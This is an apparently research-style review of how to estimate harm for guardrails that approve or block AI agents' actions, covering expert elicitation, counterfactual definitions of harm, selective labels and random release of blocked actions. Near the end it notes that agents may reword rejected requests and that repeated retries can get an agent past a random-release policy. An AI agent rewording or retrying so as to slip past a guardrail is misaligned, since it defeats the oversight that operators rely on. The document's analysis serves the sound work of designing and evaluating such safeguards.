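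There is good evidence that experts need checking. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. That comparison favours performance weighting because it uses the same questions that set the weights. Analysts can hold back some calibration questions as a test, but they can rarely test the estimates they wanted, because the true values seldom become known. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that equal weighting also makes an assumption, that differences between experts' scores are due to chance.

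It's less clear that a good record on ordinary questions helps with catastrophes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

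Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these 38 and their estimates of long-run risk. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would therefore do little to settle the argument about that risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from the specialists.

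### Underwriting disasters that have never happened

A tree can include only failures that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then commission a new story and repeat the process.

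Their model is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like this has happened there, but insurers know which nearby buildings and workers they cover.

A scenario's expected cost is its frequency multiplied by its average loss. If underwriters expect a $50 billion disaster once in 1,000 years, it adds $50 million a year to the expected cost. An analyst who notices only a fifth of such scenarios would leave out $40 million of that on average. Keeping the analysts and underwriters separate also lets the underwriters assign a very low frequency to a frightening but far-fetched scenario.

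The car bomb exercise is better evidence for estimating losses than for estimating frequencies, because insurers estimated what a described attack would cost, not how likely it was. A guardrail requires an estimate of likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues also use the underwriters' estimates as the standard for calculating what other analysts miss, though they acknowledge that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check".

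### Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

Forecasters usually try harder when someone will score them. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If the other team is able and hard-working, its median should be close to the truth, so each person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the median. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes this as a version of output agreement, which rewards people for matching answers.

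In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group by random draw. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the control group (−0.32).

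So people can be motivated to forecast well without a promise to check their answers against the truth. But anyone could research these questions, and the forecasters could draw on long records of similar outcomes. With less evidence, agreement may show only that everyone made the same mistake. For instance, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Under reciprocal scoring, a member of that group who privately believed the chance was 50% would have scored best by answering about 2%.

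Forecasters can also agree out of laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If two of them know that the third always does the careful work, only the 500 million answer is stable. However, this assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

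Analysts can also check forecasts against each other. Suppose a predictor gives a deletion a 4% chance of destroying data and a 6% chance of both destroying data and angering customers. The second event can't be more likely than the first, so the two errors must add up to at least 2 percentage points, whatever the true probabilities are. Such checks need no outcomes, and a computer can run thousands of them on an automated predictor. But a predictor can pass them and still be inaccurate. A consistent predictor would remain consistent if it divided the probability of every harmful outcome by 100 and added the probability removed to "no harm".

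### Belief and plausibility

A probability of 25% might come from thousands of similar cases or from a guess, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes separating what people know from what they don't. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

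In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one side with a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume stars are as common on the hidden sides as on those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

For a catastrophe, an expert divides a total of 1 between evidence that it will happen (C), evidence that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

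Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C/(C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 and an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 both give a probability of 25%, although the first considers the evidence complete and the second has almost none. Asking only for a probability hides this difference, which should affect whether a policymaker pays for more research. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief and disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know.

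These measures fit the missing outcomes of a guardrail well. In the earlier example, the guardrail blocked 4% of actions, and 1% of the rest caused harm. That makes C = 0.0096, N = 0.9504 and I = 0.04. Belief is 0.96% and Plausibility is 4.96%, the same as Manski's bounds. The formula for probability gives 1%, which is right only if the blocked actions would have caused harm at the same rate as the executed ones.

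The measures are harder to use when experts disagree. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Lohn works through what they jointly imply:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | How to combine them | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's rule or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
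| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the last two rows, the weight on contradictory expert judgements is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule drops that weight and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and says Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. The main aim is to describe and communicate risk better. Murray and colleagues considered similar methods for their models and noted that the calculations can be demanding.

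### Deciding with a range

The CSET brief suggests that a high Plausibility may justify stronger action, but it gives no rule for turning these numbers into a decision. Decision theory has several such rules, the simplest of which is to choose the option with the best worst case.

Suppose experts agree only that deleting a folder has between a 0.05% and a 5% chance of destroying data that the company needs. The deletion saves $2,000, and losing the data would cost $1 million. Making a separate copy first costs $1,000 and reduces the possible loss to $10,000. The expected results are:

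| Option | If the chance of harm is 0.05% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +$1,500 | −$48,000 |
| Copy, then delete | +$995 | +$500 |
| Block | $0 | $0 |

Copying the folder first is the best option under the worst-case rule. It is also the best option under a less pessimistic rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one. The largest regret is $48,500 for deleting now, $505 for copying first and $1,500 for blocking. Neither rule requires deciding where in the range the true chance lies.

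The worst-case rule becomes very cautious when people know little. If the range were 0% to 100%, copying first could lose $9,000, and the rule would block the deletion every time. The operator would then never see an outcome that could narrow the range.

Defenders of probability reply that a guardrail has to allow or block each action, so it uses a threshold whether or not anyone states a probability. If copying isn't possible, deleting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.2% ($2,000 divided by $1 million). An operator who blocks the deletion is acting as if the chance were higher. On this view, it is more honest to state a number that others can criticise.

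People who prefer ranges can accept the threshold and still deny that acting on it reveals a single probability. Blocking is right at both 0.3% and 90%, so the decision to block doesn't show which probability the operator believes. Bets show the difference between a single probability and a range more clearly. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if harm occurs. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is exactly 2% should buy the ticket at any price under $2 and sell it at any price over $2. Someone whose range is 0.05% to 5% would buy only below 5 cents and sell only above $5. No single probability explains why that person refuses both trades at every price in between.

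For some actions, an operator can also replace the estimate with a fixed rule, such as never deleting files without a tested copy. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine strict requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and to ask as well how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

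The worst-case rule answers the objection that ranges can't guide action, but the operator still depends on experts to set the upper limit. In the choice between deleting and blocking, the rule blocks the deletion if the upper limit is 5% but allows it if the limit is 0.15%.

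## Whether harm means a bad outcome or a worse one

Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a folder from a disk that would have failed that night. If harm means a bad outcome, the deletion caused harm, and the operator can label it by checking that the files are gone. If harm means a worse outcome than another action would have led to, the deletion did no harm, because the files would have been lost either way. But to apply this second definition, the operator has to know what would have happened without the deletion, which can't be observed. Under this definition, even executed actions lack a harm label.

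The calibration table and Manski's bounds used the first definition, since they count bad outcomes among executed actions. The second is often closer to what people mean by doing harm. A doctor whose patient dies hasn't harmed the patient if the disease would have killed them sooner without treatment.

### Comparing the outcome with an alternative

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is how well off the person is, the harm done by an action is the average of

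max(0, U under the default action − U under the action taken)

over everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients because half of those it kills would have survived without it. They say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, although the death rates are identical.

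Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off. The second and third conditions can give different results because the test for causation may hold some facts fixed while changing the action.

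In their main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, is assumed to need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. The definitions disagree about this case:

| Definition | Did steering into the fence harm Bob? |
|---|---|
| Bad outcome | Yes, he was injured |
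| Richens and colleagues' basic definition, with doing nothing as the default | No, doing nothing would have been worse |
| Beckers and colleagues, with no injury as the default level | Yes, but not strictly |

Beckers and colleagues reach their answer by holding fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car. With that fixed, he would have been unhurt if his car hadn't steered into the fence, so the steering caused his injury. The harm isn't strict because, without the steering, the collision would in fact have happened. Bob might reply that his car should have alerted him and that he could have swerved around the stationary car. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an available action, the harm was strict.

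The choice of default matters for guardrails. Beckers and colleagues note that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never cause harm. If a doctor's default is to follow the guidelines, following them does no harm even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Likewise, if blocking is the default, a guardrail that blocks an agent from stopping a data leak does no harm. Using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the level. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in much of Europe.

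### What a perfect trial leaves open

Under the second definition, even unlimited data from a perfect randomised trial usually can't show how many people an action harms. Suppose 10% of people have a bad outcome with a treatment and 20% have one without it. Both of these populations of 100 people would produce that result:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome either way | 10 | 0 |
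| Bad outcome only with the treatment (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
| Bad outcome only without it (helped) | 10 | 20 |
| Good outcome either way | 80 | 70 |

In both populations, 10 people have a bad outcome with the treatment and 20 without it. The treatment harms nobody in A and 10 people in B. A trial can't distinguish these populations because nobody in it is both treated and untreated.

The limits follow from simple counting. Let p₁ be the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment and p₀ the rate without it. Everyone the treatment harms has a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it, so the share harmed can't exceed either p₁ or 1 − p₀. Also, the share harmed minus the share helped equals p₁ − p₀, and the share helped can't be negative. Therefore

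max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

With p₁ = 10% and p₀ = 20%, the range is 0% to 10%.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) narrows the range by calculating these limits separately for people with different recorded features and then averaging them. He proves that this is the tightest range the data allow. Suppose a tenth of the people in the trial are frail, and 82% of them have a bad outcome with the treatment and 92% without it. For everyone else, the rates are 2% and 12%. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%. But at most 8% of the frail people can be harmed, because only 8% would have been fine without the treatment, and at most 2% of the others can be harmed, because only 2% have a bad outcome with it. The upper limit for the whole population falls from 10% to 2.6%.

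Features can also raise the lower limit. If the treatment increases bad outcomes from 4% to 18% in one half of the population and reduces them from 36% to 2% in the other, the overall rates are again 10% with treatment and 20% without, but the treatment must harm at least 7% of people. Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for nearly every combination of features where the choice of treatment matters, the outcome is certain under one of the two options.

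For guardrails, the two definitions sometimes almost agree, because bad outcomes are rare when the action is blocked. The range of possible rates of harm in the second sense is never wider than p₀, the rate of bad outcomes without the action. If files vanish after 5% of deletions but only 0.1% of the time when the guardrail blocks the deletion, between 4.9% and 5% of deletions do harm in the second sense. The definitions can differ greatly when bad outcomes are common whatever the agent does, as in medicine, or when an action only slightly changes an existing risk.

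### Whether decisions need the comparison

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that the share harmed is irrelevant to decisions. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, and no policy based on the same information can do better than treating everyone. If a doctor withholds the treatment out of concern for the share harmed, fewer patients recover, which Dawid and Senn find hard to call ethical. They also doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment the patient never received, unless the universe is fully deterministic.

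People who want to count harm separately accept the arithmetic but deny that only the number of recoveries matters. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have survived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Richens and colleagues express this by counting a harm 1 + λ times as much as a benefit of the same size, so λ = 0 gives Dawid and Senn's rule.

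Critics have also questioned whether such preferences are coherent. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil consider a choice between a one in six and a one in seven chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the safer option counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the riskier option, someone following the rule would choose the one in six chance of death, which is absurd.

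Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers make sense in a bail hearing. Suppose one in six defendants would be rearrested if released and one in seven if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks harm caused by the state is more than 1.2 times as bad as harm it fails to prevent should release the defendants. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they rank complete sets of potential outcomes rather than only the outcomes that occur.

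Comparing options two at a time can still rank them in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three ways to manage tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would, but weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. A guardrail that always compares actions with blocking would avoid this problem because each action would have a single harm score.

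Dawid and Senn's practical objection is that the share of patients harmed is almost never known. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answer that a decision may need only an upper limit on that share. They use the same trial, in which treatment raises recovery by 28 percentage points, and set λ = 2, so that a harm counts three times as much as a benefit. Treatment is then justified if it harms fewer than 14% of patients (28 divided by 2). They add an invented observational study in which patients choose whether to be treated, and this choice serves as an extra feature of the kind Kallus uses.

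| Evidence and assumptions | Share harmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% to 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and observational study | 0% to 16% | Undecided |
| Both, if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0% to 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, if treatment never prevents a recovery | 0% | Treat |

This answers the practical objection in some cases, but the third row depends on an assumption that the data can contradict but never confirm.

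In Watson and Beckers' model, even a useless treatment can count as harming patients when outcomes depend on chance. If everyone has a 50% chance of recovery with or without the treatment, and the two outcomes are independent, it "harms" 25% of patients and "helps" another 25%. Watson and Beckers suggest using a lower λ to allow for this kind of harm. It seems simpler to ignore it, as Dawid and Senn's rule does. The case for counting harm separately is much stronger when the harm has a known mechanism, as when a drug poisons some patients.

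### Comparing two separate probabilities

Some designs avoid the unknown share by estimating the probability of a bad outcome with and without the action and comparing the two. The Scientist AI guardrail does this when it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Sawant and Stensrud call an action harmful in the "interventionist" sense if it makes the average outcome worse. Neither comparison requires knowing how one person would fare under both options.

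An operator can also check the two probabilities on different cases, using executed actions to measure how often bad outcomes follow when the agent acts and blocked actions to measure how often they follow when it doesn't. The second measurement requires someone to keep watching after a block, and the log still doesn't record what the blocked actions would have done.

The comparison can't distinguish populations A and B, or Richens and colleagues' two treatments, but it does find harm whenever the data can prove that there is some. Kallus's lower limit is above zero only if the action makes the average outcome worse for some recorded group, and comparing the two probabilities within that group also shows that the action does so. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves a similar agreement under the assumptions that Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller used to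 argue that counterfactuals are essential.

Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, even without hidden factors, data can support a penalty only if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain a defendant. The data can support a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because this depends only on the outcome of release, but not an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because this depends on the same person's outcomes under both release and supervision. With only two options, such as allow and block, any penalty the data can support ranks policies the same way as an ordinary penalty on actual outcomes.

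### Staying close to a standard of care

Another approach uses conformal prediction to put a cautious limit on the unobserved outcome. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) applies this to a search for better treatments. Bayesian optimisation tries options one at a time and uses the results to decide what to try next. The "safe" version, SafeOpt, tries only options predicted to meet a safety constraint. Here the constraint is that a patient should do no worse than under the standard of care, within a tolerance ω.

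The method works as follows:

1. Use split conformal prediction, weighted if another policy produced the data, to set an upper limit that the outcome under the standard of care stays below with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Give the patient the new treatment and record the outcome.
3. Count a violation if the outcome is more than ω below the upper limit.
4. Become more cautious if violations are too frequent, and less cautious if they are rare.

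For example, suppose the standard drug is expected to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points and the upper limit is 16. With a tolerance of 3, the new drug must lower it by at least 13 points to avoid a violation. The limit is sometimes too low, so the method sets a target violation rate below the one the user allows. If the user allows a 5% violation rate and ε is 1%, the target is (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%.

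This constraint concerns individual patients, but it needs no joint distribution because it assumes each patient would have done nearly as well as possible under the standard of care. With yes-or-no outcomes, this means every bad outcome counts as a violation. In the trial with rates of 10% and 20%, 80% of untreated people do well, so a 99% upper limit on the untreated outcome is "good". The violation rate is therefore the full 10% who do badly with the treatment, the top of the 0% to 10% range. The method is more informative for outcomes on a scale, such as blood pressure, if the predictor is accurate.

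Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, which supplied the true counterfactual outcomes, and on film ratings. For the films, they assumed that a user's recorded rating of the standard recommendation was the rating the user would have given it. The violations the method counted stayed below the allowed rate, and only a few of them were real. Unconstrained optimisation far exceeded the allowed rate.

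The guarantee requires correct weights. If the upper limits are loose or the tolerance is small, the method is overcautious and keeps returning to the standard of care. Comparing a treatment with several standards also uses up some of the allowance. With four estimated limits at ε = 1% each, a 5% allowance leaves a target of about 1%. Avery and colleagues counted the real violations in the simulator, but nobody could do this in a clinical trial because each patient's outcome under the standard of care would remain unknown.

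## Whether blocked actions can ever be sampled

Under either definition of harm, an operator needs to know how often an action leads to a bad outcome when the agent carries it out. A guardrail with a fixed threshold blocks every action that scores above it. The operator could let a few of these actions through at random, much as researchers assign treatments in a trial, but some of them would do real damage.

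### What a propensity of zero leaves open

Reweighting can't help with actions that the guardrail always blocks, because no executed action can represent them. Their prediction set should therefore contain both "harm" and "no harm".

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, proves the same for averages. If doctors never start a treatment in a certain kind of patient, the records are compatible with every possible average outcome for those patients. In Cao's example, people who lose a lot of weight early on a weight-loss drug and have no side effects almost never stop after six months, so the records can't show what stopping would do to them. A simulated patient still produces an answer, which looks just like the answers supported by data. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that a range is the correct result in such cases and shouldn't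 be blamed on a weak method.

An operator can make overlap appear by describing actions more coarsely. If the log records only "deletes a folder", the guardrail seems to allow some deletions and block others, so every deletion appears to have a propensity above zero. But the guardrail's decisions depended on details the log omits, and the deletions it allowed are probably the safer ones. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that recording more features can reduce hidden confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve.

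Some comparisons between policies don't need the missing outcomes. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that a log with randomised choices can give the exact difference between two policies if both choose the never-logged actions equally often. An operator could therefore compare a new guardrail with the old one if both block the same categories and differ only on actions that sometimes ran. The comparison wouldn't show whether blocking those categories is justified.

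### Predictions that decide which labels arrive

Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the guardrail's predictions determine its next training set. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write the distribution of labelled cases as proportional to

P(Y | X) × π(execute | X) × P(X)

where π is the policy that was in use. If the guardrail wrongly blocks a harmless category, π is zero there and the new training data contain none of it. A predictor that goes on blocking the category loses nothing on those data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a threshold rule can therefore be the best possible on the labelled cases and still be worse than the best rule for the whole population. They recommend policies that give every kind of case some chance of acceptance. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels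 Problem*, found that in one version of the problem the best policy does this whatever it currently believes.

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described how the payments company Stripe retrained its credit card fraud model after a year of blocking suspicious charges. The method and the amount of data were the same as the year before, but the new model was much worse. The blocked charges were missing from the new data, and Manapat said that changes in fraudsters' behaviour didn't explain such a large drop. According to the summary of a Stripe talk at PyData, models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had stopped.

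Guardrails for AI agents have very few labels for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The company had 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff but only 52 real dangerous ones, and the classifier missed 17% of those. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions were labelled dangerous because employees denied them or people flagged them afterwards, so the labels record judgements and not necessarily outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the current classifier is also designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending private code to an outside address.

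### Calibration that looks perfect in the log

Some systems recalibrate after every outcome instead of once. The standard method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which sets how wide the next prediction set is. After each round it makes the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. A miss therefore makes the next set wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower.

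*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when the predictions influence which actions run, and distinguishes three kinds of coverage. Suppose a guardrail receives 500 requests to delete test folders and 500 to delete live ones. It allows a random 475 of the test deletions and 25 of the live ones. The prediction sets contain the true outcome for 440 of the 475 and 10 of the 25. For the 500 blocked requests, the sets for what happens after a block contain the true outcome 450 times.

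| Coverage | Averaged over | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All requests, using whichever decision the guardrail made | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Action-conditional | Only the requests that the agent executed | 450 of 500, or 90% |
| Counterfactual | All requests, as if the agent had executed every one | About 66% |

Marginal and action-conditional coverage both look perfect when computed directly from the log. Counterfactual coverage is much lower because the sets often miss the true outcome for live folders, which make up half the requests but only 5% of the executed ones.

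The adaptive method guarantees marginal coverage close to its target for any sequence of outcomes. With a starting miss rate of 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and 20,000 rounds, coverage must end within about 0.9 percentage points of the target. But Qiao and colleagues point out that this guarantee would hold even if the sets often contained every outcome or none.

Giving each action its own threshold doesn't help if the threshold is based on that action's logged outcomes. Qiao and colleagues prove this using an example with two situations and two actions. In their example, however long the log gets, the error in counterfactual coverage is at least a constant times the largest difference between the outcome distributions of two actions in the same situation. In one experiment, where propensities could be as low as 0.001, prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained only about 42% of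 the outcomes that the worst-covered action would have had.

In a test with five actions, the adaptive method's accuracy depended more on how the policy chose an action than on how often it did. The method missed its target by 19 points for an action that the policy took half the time, because the policy chose it according to the situation. It missed by less than one point for two actions that the policy took only at random, in 5% of rounds each.

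### Correcting the updates

Qiao and colleagues' correction gives each action a its own working miss rate and replaces errₜ with

Zₜ(a) = 1{action a was taken} × 1{its set missed} / πₜ(a)

where πₜ(a) is the action's propensity and each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. At a propensity of 0.01, one observed miss counts as 100. With 20,000 rounds and their recommended step size, √(0.01/20,000) or about 0.0007, a single miss lowers the working miss rate by about 0.07, for example from 10% to 3%. Every round without an observed miss raises it by 0.00007.

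A doubly robust version adds a model's estimate μ̂ of the chance of a miss:

Zₜ(a) = μ̂ + 1{action a was taken} × (1{its set missed} − μ̂) / π̂ₜ(a)

The remaining bias is the model's error multiplied by the error in the estimated propensity π̂. If the model is off by 10 points and the propensity by 20%, the bias is about 2 points.

In a simulation with two actions, the standard method's counterfactual coverage was off by 25 points, while both corrected methods were off by less than 2. When Qiao and colleagues supplied false propensities, the weighted method was again off by 25 points, but the doubly robust method was off by only 3. On tasks built from a fashion retailer's recommendation data and from share prices, the standard method was already within 3 points of its target, and the corrections made little difference.

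The error of the corrected methods is on the order of 1/√(T × floor), where T is the number of rounds and the floor is the lowest propensity any action can have. Apart from constant factors, no method can do better in the worst case unless it often gives uninformative sets. The errors in tests with ten actions, apparently over 20,000 rounds, fit this rate fairly well. The fourth column shows results for an online version of the off-policy methods by Taufiq, Zhang and their colleagues, and the last shows the average extra loss from not taking the best action.

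| Propensity floor | 1/√(T × floor) | Error, doubly robust | Error, weighted quantiles | Cost of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds or a floor four times as high. Late labels increase the error, which matters for harm that people discover only weeks afterwards. A delay of 1,000 rounds raised the doubly robust method's error from 6 to 14 points.

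The theory requires the minimum probability of taking each action to be above zero. If the policy never takes an action, Zₜ(a) is always 0, as if the sets had never missed. This is the same mistake as logging blocked actions as "no incident". The weighted update would start with a set containing every outcome, then switch to an empty set once the working miss rate reached 1.

A very good predictor can avoid the problem without exploration. In another simulation, Qiao and colleagues divided each prediction error by the true spread of outcomes for that action and situation, and the standard method's error fell from 28 points to 0.7. They knew the true spread because they had written the simulation. Estimating the spread from past data also helped, but an operator has no such data for a category that the guardrail has always blocked.

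### Retraining when people respond

Blocking can also change what people and agents try next. A lender's decisions affect its customers' credit scores, and an agent may reword requests that a guardrail keeps rejecting. Research on performative prediction studies models that change the population they describe. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the population responds mildly enough, repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Once in use, a stable model fits the resulting data better than any other model would. They assumed that the developer sees a label for everyone.

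*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption. It shows that retraining only on accepted cases can end as far from the stable model as the range of available models allows, even if the population doesn't respond to the model. In its example, restated here in terms of loans, every applicant would repay. Type A makes up 90% of applicants and type B 10%. The model has one adjustable number, which can only make B look safer than A. With labels for everyone, the best value is zero, which treats the two types alike. At any value above zero, the lender rejects every A. It then sees only B applicants, all of whom repay, so a higher value always fits the data better. Retraining pushes the number to its maximum, where the model is most confident that the rejected 90% would default.

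Their remedy is to use real labels for accepted cases and assume the worst for rejected ones, within limits on each case's probability. Retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, and the distance shrinks as the limits get narrower. To narrow them, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the probability changes by at most L for each unit of difference between two cases. If L is 0.15 and executed actions of some kind cause harm 5% of the time, a blocked action two units away has at most a 35% probability of causing harm.

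They tested this in a lending simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The limits for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 points, and the method came closer to the stable model than any other method without access to the hidden labels. A doubly robust method diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold violates its assumptions.

The result depends on L, which the team supplied in the main experiments. They acknowledge that L can't be determined from accepted cases alone. When they estimated L from data, they used a small set of applicants whom the lender had accepted at random.

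### What random release costs

Suppose a guardrail blocks 100,000 actions a year, and 2% of them would have caused harm. Letting through a random 1% gives 1,000 labels and causes about 20 harms. If exactly 20 of the 1,000 actions cause harm, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If the guardrail had predicted 20% for these actions, the operator would learn that it was far too cautious, stopping about 98,000 harmless actions a year to prevent about 2,000 harmful ones.

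Estimating the rate of harm more precisely requires letting more harm occur. When harm is rare, the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many harms the operator sees. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 380 harms, whether the rate is 2% or 0.02%, but the lower rate requires 100 times as many releases.

Stripe decided that this was worth paying for. Manapat described a simple policy of letting through 5% of the charges the model would have blocked, and illustrated it with made-up numbers. Of a million charges, the model scores 100,000 as suspicious, and Stripe lets 5,000 of them through. Each of those 5,000 represents 20 suspicious charges, so if 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the suspicious group contains about 80,000 frauds. If the charges the model approved include another 10,000 frauds, the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

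A better policy releases fewer charges as the score rises, because the model is least certain near its threshold and charges with the highest scores are nearly always fraud. The company can then set a monthly budget for deliberate losses. But if it releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring charges, each one released has a weight of 10,000 and can shift the estimates a lot. Manapat also recommended releasing or blocking a customer's whole payment session, since repeated attempts aren't independent. There is another reason to do this for agents, because an agent that tries 20 times, with a separate 5% chance of release each time, will get through at least once about 64% of the time.

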